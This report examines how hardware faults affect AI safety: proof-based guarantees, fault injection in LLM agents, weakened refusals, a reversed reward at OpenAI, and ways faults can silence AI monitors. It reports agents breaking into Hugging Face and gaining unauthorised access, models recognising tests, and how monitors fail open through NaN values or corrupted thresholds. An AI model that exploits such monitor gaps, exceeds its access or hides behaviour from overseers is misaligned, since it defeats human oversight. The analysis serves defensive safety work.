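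Engineers can also design a system so that fewer faults matter. One way is to leave a margin. In the digit example, the lead was still at least 1.5 after any allowed change to the image, so a fault that shifts the lead by less than 1.5 cannot change the answer. Another way is to put a small limiter after the network that cuts every steering command to the permitted range. An error in the network's billions of calculations can still cause bad steering, but only a fault in or after the limiter could push a command outside that range. The limiter also needs an explicit check for NaN.

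### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want AI safety to rely much more on proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification or an upper limit on the chance that it does. The paper lists a 2023 proposal by two of its co-authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, as a central example.

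The case for this approach rests largely on the limits of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it, and conditions may change after testing ends. They cite bridge building as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate was below 0.4% per decade after engineers gained a deeper theoretical understanding.

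The main objection is that a proof about a mathematical model may not hold in the real world. seL4's developers, who rely on proofs themselves, acknowledge that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and need other evidence. The verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested failed because a network's formula differs from the program that computes it, which suggests how easily a model can leave out something important. There is far more to get right in a model of how people, companies and other machines will react to an AI system.

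Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that concepts like harm and causation are hard to define formally. They propose using several specifications or world models at once, and having the models overestimate possible effects where they can. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether anyone can build a world model good enough for a useful guarantee. In the bound above, a wrong world model falls under the second term, which a proof based on that model can't reduce.

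Hardware faults alone are a weak argument against guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues include hardware in the system that the guarantee should cover, so a world model could allow for chips that fail at a given rate. The guarantee would then be a limit on the chance of harm. Engineers know the rate only roughly, but they can measure it, add checks and run important calculations on several chips. They have no comparable way to measure how often a model of human behaviour will be wrong.

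### Checking a proof again

A fault can also occur while a computer is producing or checking a proof. The remedy is a proof certificate, a record of the proof that another program can check. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it. For example, factoring 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm the answer, 83 × 97, with one multiplication.

A small separate program can recheck proofs from Isabelle/HOL, the main proof assistant behind seL4. If engineers run this checker on different machines, a false proof caused by a defective chip would pass every check only if a second error occurred elsewhere. Using a different checker also protects against a software bug in the first one.

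Repeated checking also makes the reliability of the proof's producer less important. Murray developed proofs with AI tools and checked them with the proof assistant Rocq. Murray still had to review the definitions, the axioms and the wording of the main theorems, because a proof assistant can't check whether a theorem expresses what its author intended.

Some verifiers don't produce a certificate and report only that they found no counterexample, so engineers have to repeat the whole search to confirm the result. A certificate also applies to only one set of weights, and a memory fault may change the weights of the deployed model. Operators can detect such a change by regularly comparing checksums of the weights while the model is in use.

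## Whether safety behaviour learned in training survives faults

Tests showing that a language model will refuse harmful requests are presumably run on healthy machines. To learn whether a hardware fault weakens refusals, researchers need to introduce a fault and test again. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, by Aiden Rubey and colleagues, is the first systematic study of random faults in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools and reading the results.

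### Agents with one wrong weight

Rubey and colleagues ran agents 6,814 times on 218 tasks. More than 2,400 runs had no fault. In each of the other runs, of which there were over 4,300, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen model weight and left it wrong for the whole run. The tools and simulated environment worked normally. Each task had 8 to 13 fault-free runs and 15 to 25 faulted runs, and each faulted run had a new random fault.

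The researchers flipped two bits because ECC would correct a single flip. Standard ECC would still report two flips in the same word, so a silent fault of this kind is more likely in memory without ECC, or on a server where a defective circuit produced a wrong weight while the model was loading.

The tasks came from three benchmarks. In HomeBench, a model writes commands for smart-home devices. In AgentDojo, an agent works for a user while some of the material it reads contains instructions planted by an attacker. Agentic Misalignment puts an agent in situations where it has to make serious decisions alone, and measures how often it does something harmful. The study reports results for its main model, Qwen3.6-27B, on all three benchmarks, and for Qwen3.8-27B and Granite4.1-30B on the last two.

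Much of the damage was easy to see. On HomeBench, Qwen3.6's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, and its average output grew from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens. Across the three benchmarks, output grew by 38%, and 96% of the extra tokens came from runs where the model repeated a single token until it reached its limit. This happened in 11.3% of Qwen3.6's faulted runs on AgentDojo, and none of them recovered, because the benchmark stops an agent that takes no valid action.

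Agents sometimes recovered from a malformed tool call. Qwen3.6 still completed the task in 24.4% of the runs with such an error, either by detecting that nothing had changed or by comparing its call with the required format. Qwen3.8 made malformed calls in 61.4% of its faulted runs, yet it completed more tasks with faults (57%) than without (51%). Many of its malformed calls were probably unrelated to the faults.

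After a few faults, the agent still wrote fluently and formatted its actions correctly, but their content was wrong. In one run it misread a number, in another it changed a transaction without a reason, and in a third it reported a problem to the wrong recipient. A program that checks only the format of an action would accept all three.

### Harmful actions and planted instructions

The table shows how often each model behaved unsafely, first without a fault and then with one faulty weight. The last column comes from a classifier, a separate program that labelled the agent's behaviour as harmful or not.

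| Model | Followed planted instructions | Took a harmful action | Classifier found harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7% → 32.5% | 33.3% → 42.2% | 38.9% → 46.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6% → 3.0% | 5.6% → 3.4% | 11.1% → 6.7% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 51.3% → 49.7% | 5.6% → 4.5% | 5.6% → 4.5% |

The rise in harmful actions for Qwen3.6, from 33.3% without faults to 42.2% with them, probably rests on few runs. Every fault-free rate in the last two columns is a multiple of one in 18 (33.3% is six in 18, and 5.6% is one in 18), which suggests 18 fault-free runs per model. The faulted rates fit about 90 runs per model. If those counts are right, a gap this large would arise by chance about half the time even if faults had no effect. For Qwen3.8 and Granite, a single harmful run would account for the fault-free rate of 5.6%, so the small drops are almost no evidence of an effect.

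Reliably detecting a difference between 33.3% and 42.2% would take roughly 460 fault-free runs and 460 faulted ones. Rubey and colleagues call for "more rigorous statistical analyses" to separate the effects of faults from the normal variation between runs. Their study doesn't establish whether random faults make agents more harmful on average.

Faults hardly changed how often agents followed planted instructions. The researchers compared pairs of fault-free and faulted runs, and counted only pairs in which the agent did the user's task correctly and encountered the planted instruction. This is sensible, because an agent that produces gibberish can't follow an attacker's instructions, and counting it would make faults look protective. But the rule might also exclude agents that a fault caused to abandon the user's task and work for the attacker instead.

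### One fault that weakened resistance

The averages for planted instructions combine thousands of possible faults, most of which may do nothing. To see what one fault could do, Rubey and colleagues took a random fault that had already led to a successful attack and tested Qwen3.6 with that fault on all the AgentDojo samples. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% on tasks set in the messaging program Slack.

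The corrupted model completed 58% of the users' tasks, compared with 56% for the healthy model, so an operator who tracked only completed tasks would have seen a slight improvement.

The strength of this evidence depends on the number of samples, which the study does not report. With 100 attacks on each version of the model, chance alone would produce a gap of 12 percentage points or more about 8% of the time, and with 500 it would almost never do so. The researchers also picked this fault because it had caused a failure, so the result shows what a random fault can do but not how often random faults have this effect.

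Such faults could be fairly common while barely changing the average. If one random fault in a hundred raised the success rate by 12 points and the rest had no effect, the average would rise by 0.12 points. The measured differences were larger, between 0.2 and 1.6 points, and went in both directions.

The main experiment could not have found these faults, because it used each one for only one run. When an agent follows a planted instruction once, the cause may be the fault or the model's ordinary weakness. Replaying each fault on the whole benchmark would distinguish the two. If researchers did this with 300 random faults and none seriously weakened the model, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of random faults do. They could not test every fault, because a model with 27 billion 16-bit weights has about 3.2 trillion possible faults that flip two bits of a single weight.

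General answer quality follows the same pattern. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped random bits in 500 copies of a small language model. Most copies stayed close to normal, but 26 collapsed.

### The region in which refusals hold

Work on fine-tuning offers one explanation for the gap between the average and the worst case. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured how far a model's weights can move before it stops refusing. They took four open models with seven or eight billion weights, chose a random direction *d* in which to change all the weights at once, and computed

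*f*(*α*) = *S*(*θ* + *α* *d*),

where *θ* is the original weights, *α* is the size of the change and *S* is the share of 80 harmful requests that the model did not refuse. They scaled *d* so that *α* = 0.1 changes each layer by 10% of its norm.

The models refused about as reliably as before when their weights stayed near the original values, but refusals collapsed almost at once beyond a certain distance. Peng and colleagues call the safe region a safety basin and found one in all four models. The models' general ability instead declined gradually from the start. The models still wrote fluent text outside the basin, so a model can lose its refusals without producing the gibberish that would alert an operator.

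A single bit flip usually moves the weights a tiny distance by this measure. A layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights of typical size 0.02 has a norm of about 82. If a fault turns one weight from 0.02 to −0.02, the change is 0.04, or 0.05% of the norm. A flip in the top exponent bit is the exception, but it would probably ruin the model's text along with its refusals.

The direction in which the fault moved Qwen3.6's weights may explain why the model became easier to attack but stayed useful, which the distance they moved can't explain. *AsFT* (2025), a study of how to keep models safe during fine-tuning, found that the basin is much narrower in some directions than in others. A model tolerated large changes along the line on which safety training had moved its weights, but quickly became unsafe when the weights moved in certain directions at right angles to that line.

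Tests that change a model's weights at random almost never move them far along any particular direction. In a space with *n* dimensions, two random directions overlap by about √(2/(π*n*)) on average, a formula that Peng and colleagues use in their analysis. For seven billion weights, this is about 0.00001, so a random change to all the weights has only about a hundred-thousandth of its length along any direction chosen in advance. A model can therefore pass many such tests while remaining fragile in a few directions. A fault in a single weight is a more concentrated change, and a few weights may matter far more than others to one kind of behaviour.

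Random changes can also make a model safer in some respects. Peng and colleagues found that slightly changing the weights made certain prompts written to defeat one particular model's refusals much less effective. When results are averaged over many faults, such gains could offset some of the losses.

The sharp edge of the basin also matters for faults during training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) concludes that one large update can take a model from safe to unsafe, while many small ones might leave it inside the basin. Clipping and the optimizer turn most enormous gradient errors into modest updates, which should help, but a wrong value written directly into the weights bypasses both.

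None of this has been confirmed for real hardware faults. The basin experiments changed all the weights together, used models from 2023 and 2024, and recognised refusals by searching for typical phrases. They give a reason to expect that many faults will be harmless and a rare few will cause severe failures. The single replayed fault suggests the same.

### Random faults and chosen faults

Tahmasivand and colleagues note in their work on defences that faults chosen by an attacker can remove a model's refusals. An attacker would look for the faults that random tests miss, so the low average harm of random faults is not evidence of security against deliberate ones. A safety case can treat random faults as a failure rate, but for deliberate faults it has to assess who can reach the hardware and what protects the weights.

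Some defences work against both random and deliberate errors. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) stores an error-correcting code in low-order bits of the model's own weights. These bits hardly affect the output, and the code needs no extra memory. Each block of the code can repair only a limited number of wrong bits, so an attacker who knew which weights shared a block could try to overload it. *SANAI* assigns weights to blocks with a secret key, so errors introduced by an attacker without the key are spread over the blocks much as random ones would be.

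In tests on ten image models and ten language models, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of normal when up to 12% of bits were wrong. The simulated errors hit only the protected layers and not the layers holding the check bits, which is a generous assumption for a real memory fault.

A more important limit for safety behaviour is that Rahaman and colleagues choose which layers to protect using measures of general performance, such as how much accuracy drops when faults hit a layer. If a layer matters a lot to refusals but little to accuracy, it would go unprotected. Developers could add refusal tests to the ranking of layers, and the same change would improve any defence that protects only the most sensitive parts of a model.

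### A reversed reward at OpenAI

Beyond weakened refusals, some people fear a total failure, in which a single wrong sign trains a system towards the opposite of its goal. The fear comes from reinforcement learning, where a program gives each of the model's outputs a numerical reward and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. If the reward has the wrong sign, training makes the worst outputs more likely.

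This has happened once in a well-documented case, through a software bug. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, describes training a language model to continue texts in a positive tone. People compared continuations, and a second model learned from their choices to predict which ones they would like. Its prediction served as the reward. A penalty for straying too far from natural language kept the text coherent.

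Ziegler and colleagues describe a code change that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for departing from natural language. The model continued to write natural language, probably because two sign changes in the penalty cancelled out. If *r* is the reward, *D* is the distance from natural language and 0.1 is the weight of the penalty, training should have maximised *r* − 0.1*D*. Reversing the whole expression gives −*r* + 0.1*D*, which favours strange text. Reversing the penalty again gives −*r* − 0.1*D*, which favours fluent text that people dislike.

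The table shows the effect with invented numbers. The highest score in each column wins.

| Continuation | *r* | *D* | Intended: *r* − 0.1*D* | Everything reversed: −*r* + 0.1*D* | Only the reward reversed: −*r* − 0.1*D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant and fluent | 2 | 1 | **1.9** | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| Offensive and fluent | −3 | 5 | −3.5 | 3.5 | **2.5** |
| Gibberish | −1 | 50 | −6 | **6** | −4 |

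The instructions told human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, but the model soon produced nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. They suggest an equivalent of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any factory worker stop the production line. With such a mechanism, any rater could have stopped the training run.

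### Designs that are one error from the worst outcome

Two years before that paper, Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* that developers should make such reversals impossible in the most powerful systems. Yudkowsky uses "hyperexistential risk" to mean the risk of an outcome worse than everyone dying quickly. The essay appeared on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment.

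Suppose an AI system contains a complete and exact description of human values, a function *V* that assigns a number to every possible outcome, and the system tries to maximize *V*. Changing one sign in its design would make it maximize −*V* instead and bring about whatever humans consider worst. Yudkowsky gives the example of a cosmic ray changing the sign. Extortion is another concern, because someone could work out from *V* what to threaten the system with.

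An obvious fix is to add a decoy. The system maximises *U* = *V* + *W*, where *W* assigns a huge negative value to something harmless that would otherwise never happen, such as the creation of a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. If *V* ranges from −100 to 100 and the paper counts as −1,000, a system with a reversed *U* gains at most 100 from human misery but about 1,000 from the paper. It would therefore fill the universe with paper, which might still kill everyone but would cause nothing worse.

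Yudkowsky rejects this patch. A system able to design its own successor would realise that the paper is a danger only because *W* mentions it. The best way to prevent the paper from existing would be to leave *W* out of the successor, which would remove the protection. A better decoy might be an event that would sometimes happen anyway, with a weight so small that the system spends little effort preventing it. Even this decoy would work only if the error reversed all of *U*. If the error reversed only *V*, the system would maximise −*V* + *W*, avoiding the decoy and pursuing the worst outcome for humans.

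The essay's deeper solution is to leave the dangerous information out of the system. An early system could have a limited task and avoid any effect on the world that its operators had not approved. It would not need to know which outcomes people consider worse than death, so reversing its goal could not direct it toward them. If people trained such a system on labelled examples, they could give death and everything worse the same label, "bad".

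The OpenAI incident is a small example of why this advice is useful. The raters' instructions treated explicit text as especially bad, so the reversed reward trained the model to produce it. If the raters had given all unsuitable text the same low rating, the reversed reward would not have favoured explicit text over other unsuitable text. But the model would also have learned less about which mistakes to avoid most carefully, which is a real drawback when the reward has the right sign.

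Yudkowsky does not apply the principle to every disaster. A calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is close to one that gives −34, and engineers just try to prevent the error. Similarly, any system powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it, so preventing errors may be the best approach to ordinary catastrophes. Outcomes worse than death are a much narrower category, so it is feasible to stay far from them.

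### What one flip would have to do

In Yudkowsky's cosmic ray example, the system is so poorly designed that one wrong bit can have vast effects. How closely a real training system resembles it depends on where the wrong bit is.

A reversed sign in one machine's gradient does little, because the other machines' gradients dilute it. The same arithmetic applies to rewards. If *g* is the correct update and a random share *q* of the contributions to it have the wrong sign, the average is

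(1 − *q*)*g* + *q*(−*g*) = (1 − 2*q*)*g*.

If one contribution in 1,000 is reversed, the update keeps 99.8% of its size and still points the right way, and if one in ten is reversed, it keeps 80%. Training goes backwards only if more than half of the contributions are reversed. A defective chip that reversed every sign it calculated would affect only its own share of the contributions, unless it did a calculation that all the other machines relied on.

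A bit flip in a stored setting is more dangerous than one in a value used once, because the program uses the setting at every step. Suppose the program multiplies each reward by a constant, and a flip changes that constant from 1 to −1. If each of 1,000 machines has its own copy, one wrong copy reverses a thousandth of the rewards. The flip reverses the training only if it hits a copy that all the machines read or corrupts the constant before the program distributes it.

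A random flip is very unlikely to do that. An accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory holds 640 billion bits, so a random flip in that memory has a one in 640 billion chance of hitting a particular sign bit. Programs may contain other bits that would have a similar effect if flipped, for example in a setting that selects between maximising and minimising, or in an instruction that subtracts one number from another. Even with a thousand such bits, the chance would be one in 640 million per flip, and ECC would correct most single flips in memory.

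The error would also have to survive restarts. Meta's Llama 3 training job stopped unexpectedly about once every three hours, and a restarted program normally rereads its settings from a file. A wrong constant in working memory could survive a restart only if it had also reached that file or a checkpoint.

A software bug easily meets all these conditions, because every machine runs the same faulty code until someone fixes it. The OpenAI incident is therefore good evidence of what a reversed reward can do, but it gives little reason to think a hardware fault would reverse the reward.

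### Whether people would notice in time

The incident prompted an online discussion, *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, about whether something similar could happen to a far more capable system. One participant argued that the developers would turn the system off, as OpenAI had done, because it would not learn fast enough to stop them. This participant thought that a system that starts with no knowledge and trains on the reverse of its objective would most likely learn nothing useful, and put the chance that it kills everyone before anyone notices at under one in a million.

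The OpenAI case supports this reply less than it seems to. The researchers found the problem only after the run had ended, so nobody stopped the training. The model was harmless because it was weak. Another participant said the reply could fail if a system learned faster than expected, if its operators were negligent, or if it was already capable when the error occurred.

The last possibility has become more relevant because language models now acquire most of their knowledge and skill in pre-training, before reinforcement learning begins. We can no longer assume that the system starts from nothing. The participant who gave the one-in-a-million estimate accepted that a reversed goal would be more plausible in a system that already knew a lot and took a newly inserted goal literally. Current training lies between these cases. The model is already capable, but the reward changes its behaviour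 over many steps, which gives people or programs time to detect that the outputs are getting worse.

The same discussion covered whether a reversed system could hide the problem by behaving well until its release. One reply was that a system needs time to learn how to deceive, but this is weaker for a model that already has the necessary skills. A better reply is that the reversal gives good behaviour low rewards, so training would discourage the model from pretending to behave well. Concealment is a greater danger if the reversal affects only a rare kind of task, because the model could then behave well on almost all tasks without pretending.

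Automatic tests could catch a reversed reward whatever its cause, even when nobody is monitoring the run. Before training and at regular intervals, the program could score pairs of answers in which one is clearly better, and stop if the worse answers got higher scores. The test would have to use the final number that the training step receives, because the sign can also change after the reward model produces its score. A second test could check that a few training steps make the better answers more likely.

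### How bad a reversed goal would be

Other participants in the discussion doubted that a reversed goal would lead to the worst outcome, even if nobody noticed it. To minimise human values, a system would need a correct description of them and the competence to pursue its goal, so nearly everything about it would have to be right except for one bit. A system with a poor description of human values would treat people as raw material, which would be catastrophic but not worse than death.

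The 2019 model shows that reversing a reward can do harm even if the reward describes people's values imperfectly. Its reward captured only a few preferences about text, yet the model still produced what the raters disliked most. One participant pointed out that this output, though the worst according to the reward, was nowhere near the worst possible. The better a reward describes what people value, the smaller this gap becomes. An essay about "near misses" from the website Reducing Suffering, which focuses on preventing extreme suffering, argues more broadly that almost-right alignment could, in some cases, produce far more suffering than a complete failure.

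The remaining disagreement is about how to act on very small probabilities. The participant who estimated under one in a million went no lower mainly out of caution about extremely small numbers, and thought nobody should base decisions on such a figure. Another put the chance nearer one in 30,000 because a reversal had already happened at a major AI company. Both estimates cover errors of every kind, and the reversal is evidence about software errors. An estimate for random hardware faults would also have to include the chance that a flip hits one of the few bits that matter, escapes ECC and survives every restart.

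## How faults can blind the systems that monitor AI

If a rare fault weakens a model's refusals without disturbing its other work, the remaining protection is a monitor that catches harmful actions. But monitors also run on chips that can fail, and a broken monitor can look the same as a working one that has detected nothing wrong.

### How much developers rely on monitors

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, describe AI monitors as the main oversight of the agents that developers run inside their own companies. Developers often build these monitors from their own internal models.

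Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes both real-time and offline monitors. A real-time classifier looks for agents that try to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the agent's tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Offline monitors read transcripts later and now cover most internal use of the company's frontier agents. Anthropic added the classifier after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Before that, the company relied largely on the configuration of the test environment and generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts.

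Claude also assesses its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each response, which Claude answers with the type of harm, if any, and a priority for human review. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-positive rate.

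Monitors that read a model's text may catch less in future. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore prioritizing monitors that read activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes.

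One such tool translates activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model had recognised a test without saying so. But Lindsey does not yet consider Anthropic's activation-reading tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

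### Where a fault can hide a harmful action

A fault can defeat monitoring if it occurs in the monitored model, in the monitor, or in the records that carry the monitor's findings to people. The evidence is strongest for faults in the monitored model.

*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* showed that a faulty agent can take actions that have the right format but the wrong content. A monitor that looks for bad intent may find none, because the agent's reasoning can be sound up to the token where a calculation goes wrong. To recognise the error, the monitor has to compare the action with the user's request.

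An activation monitor can miss the same error if the error occurs after the layer it reads. Suppose a model has 40 layers and the monitor reads the output of layer 20. If a multiplier fails during the computation of layer 35 and the model produces a wrong token, the layer 20 activations for that step are still correct, so the monitor gives the same score as on a healthy machine. The wrong token then becomes part of the input and may change later scores, but the agent may already have sent its command by then.

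There seems to be no published study of hardware faults in a safety classifier or an activation monitor. Rubey and colleagues altered weights only in the agents, and the earlier work they discuss covers image classifiers, video models and language models.

In the most closely related tests, by Huang and colleagues, a calculation error during the first token did the most harm to yes-or-no answers. A monitor's verdict is usually as short, so the monitor has little chance to recover from such an error.

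The arithmetic of a simple activation monitor shows how a large error can turn into a plausible score. The monitor multiplies each activation *h*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ, adds the products to a constant *b*, and converts the sum *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

*z* = *b* + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ

score = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*))

Suppose *z* should be 3, which gives a score of 0.95, meaning the action is probably harmful. A flip in the top exponent bit changes one activation from 0.5 to 1.7 × 10^38. If the monitor's weight for that activation is −0.1, *z* drops to about −1.7 × 10^37 and the score becomes 0, the strongest possible sign that the action is safe. If the weight is 0.1, the score becomes 1. Both scores are within the permitted range, so a check on the score alone would miss the error, but a check on *z* would catch it.

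A random memory fault is unlikely to hit a monitor with 4,096 weights attached to a model with eight billion, because the monitor holds only about one in every two million weights. A defective circuit used to compute every one of the monitor's scores is a bigger danger.

Self-assessment is also vulnerable to common-cause failure, because the same weights produce both the answer and the assessment. The method takes little extra compute because it reuses the conversation already in the KV cache. But if a corrupted weight or cache entry caused a harmful answer, it is still there when Claude assesses that answer and can corrupt the assessment too.

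A fault in the records can keep even a correct score from reaching anyone. Suppose a rule sends an alert when a score is above 0.8. In the 32-bit format, 0.8 is 1.6 × 2^−1, and its exponent bits are 01111110. Flipping one of the two zeros raises the threshold to 1.6 or to about 2.7 × 10^38. No score between 0 and 1 can exceed either value, so the alerts stop. Flipping one of the six ones lowers the threshold to 0.2 or less and causes many false alerts. An operator would investigate those but might take a lack of alerts as good news. Even with ECC, a defective circuit or a mistake in a configuration file could produce the same wrong threshold.

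Logs can also disappear, as database files did at Meta, and investigators may have little other evidence. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the research groups METR and Redwood Research relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board after OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. METR could not query the main model, so it could not have rerun it to fill a gap in the transcripts.

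### Failing open and failing closed

A monitor fails open if actions go ahead when it breaks, and fails closed if they stop. The way a programmer writes a single comparison can determine which happens.

A NaN can defeat a monitor in the same way it can defeat a checksum test, because "greater than", "less than" and "equal to" all return false for NaN. A rule that blocks an action when its score is above 0.8 will let the action through if the score is NaN. A rule that allows an action only when its score is between 0 and 0.8 gives the same result for every valid score, but blocks the action if the score is NaN.

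| Score the rule receives | Block if above 0.8 | Allow only if between 0 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 0.95 | Blocked | Blocked |
| NaN | Allowed | Blocked |
| −5, an impossible score | Allowed | Blocked |
| 0.02, when the correct score is 0.95 | Allowed | Allowed |

As the last row shows, this protection is limited because a rule based only on the score cannot distinguish a wrong 0.02 from a correct one.

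A single NaN can also disable a monitor for much longer than one action. Suppose a Python program stores the highest score in an agent's session and replaces it only when a new score is greater. If the stored value becomes NaN, no later score will replace it, and the alarm will stay silent for the rest of the session, even if the fault never recurs. A running average has the same problem.

A monitor may also return no score, for example because its server has crashed. Anthropic explains what its real-time classifier does after flagging an action, but not what happens when the classifier returns no result.

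Failing closed is safer, but it interrupts legitimate work. If a monitor fails to give a valid score for one action in 10,000, an agent that takes 1,000 actions has about a 10% chance of an unnecessary stop. Frequent false alarms can also make people less careful. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. A sensible compromise is to get a score from a second machine and stop the action only if that fails too. If an action could do little harm, an operator might let it proceed and review it later.

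Offline monitors can't stop an action that has already happened. Their equivalent of failing closed is to keep each transcript on the list of unreviewed work until it has a valid score.

A monitor failed open on a large scale at Anthropic. The company disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026) that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges on these platforms in that time. Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that a setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic. This was a configuration error, but a hardware fault that stopped both functions would also have left no record of flagged traffic.

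Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could check them later with Claude Sonnet 5. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers. A manual review of the other 62 found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help, according to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026).

OpenAI's monitor of written reasoning was simply not running when the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to a company statement that Henry quotes. OpenAI believes the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

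### Corrupted answers from Claude in 2025

The best documented case of corrupted output in a deployed AI service occurred at Anthropic in August and September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* describes three bugs that overlapped in time. The table combines its account with the dates in Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025).

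| Bug | What went wrong | Known extent |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, 5 August to 4 September, with 16% of requests affected in the worst hour |
| Wrong setting on TPU servers | An error while generating tokens corrupted the output | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler bug on TPUs | The step that picks out the most probable next tokens went wrong | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks |

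The 16% figure applies only to the routing error during one hour on 31 August. For most of August, that error affected a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, notes that the routing was "sticky", so a session that reached the wrong servers tended to stay there. Some users therefore got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

Anthropic opened a public incident in early September, about four weeks after the routing error began, and said that detailed user reports helped it find the bugs. Its evaluations had missed them, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). This ability to recover makes a model more tolerant of faults but also makes the faults harder to detect. Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting which conversations engineers could read. The symptoms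 also differed between hardware platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

A similar pattern appeared in 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the complaints to three product changes that affected different users at different times, while the model's weights stayed the same.

Software and configuration errors caused all of these problems, so the problems are not evidence of how often chips fail. But the 2025 incident shows that a major AI service can produce corrupted text for days while its evaluations look normal. A language-model monitor running on the same servers could have been exposed to the same errors, although none of these accounts reports that one was.

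A hardware fault would probably be harder to notice than a software bug, which can affect every server running the same code. A defective chip affects only the requests that reach it. In a service with 1,000 equally busy servers, one server handles 0.1% of requests. Even if it corrupted all of them, the share of requests affected would be 160 times smaller than in the worst hour of the routing error. Sticky routing would help, because the complaints would come from a few users whose sessions had all used the same server.

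### Checking the monitor itself

A known-answer test sends the monitor an example with a known correct verdict. LM-Fix applies the same principle to the weights of a deployed model. A monitor's test examples need to include harmful ones, because a monitor that always returns 0 would pass any test with only harmless examples.

The test also has to follow the same path as real traffic, from the user's platform to the person who receives the alert. The biological weapons classifier would have worked when tested on its own, but a single harmful example sent through the contractors' platform would have produced no block, log entry or alert.

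A person or program must then compare the result with the right answer. InfoQ quotes Mike Hearn's comment that Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only printed its outputs. A person reading them might spot a mistake, but an automatic test has to fail when the output is wrong.

Known-answer tests, like other sampled checks, detect lasting failures quickly but rare errors slowly. If one in every 100 scores comes from a test, a defective chip that corrupts scores at random will corrupt an average of about 99 real scores before it corrupts a test score.

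A monitor's ordinary false alarms can also help show whether it is working. A healthy monitor with a 1% false-positive rate has only about a one in 23,000 chance of flagging nothing in 1,000 harmless conversations, so an operator who tracks the number of flags from each server could treat a long run without flags as a warning. Tracking flags might also have exposed the gap at Anthropic. There were 378 deliberate attempts on the contractors' platforms, about eight a week, and a working classifier would probably have flagged some of them.

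Scoring a conversation again on another machine can reveal a wrong score that looks normal. Rounding may change the score slightly, so the comparison needs a small tolerance. The second machine should also work from the original text, because copying the first machine's KV cache would copy any errors in it. Self-assessment then saves much less compute, because the second machine has to read the whole conversation again. An operator could limit the extra computation by rescoring only a random sample and every action that could do serious harm.

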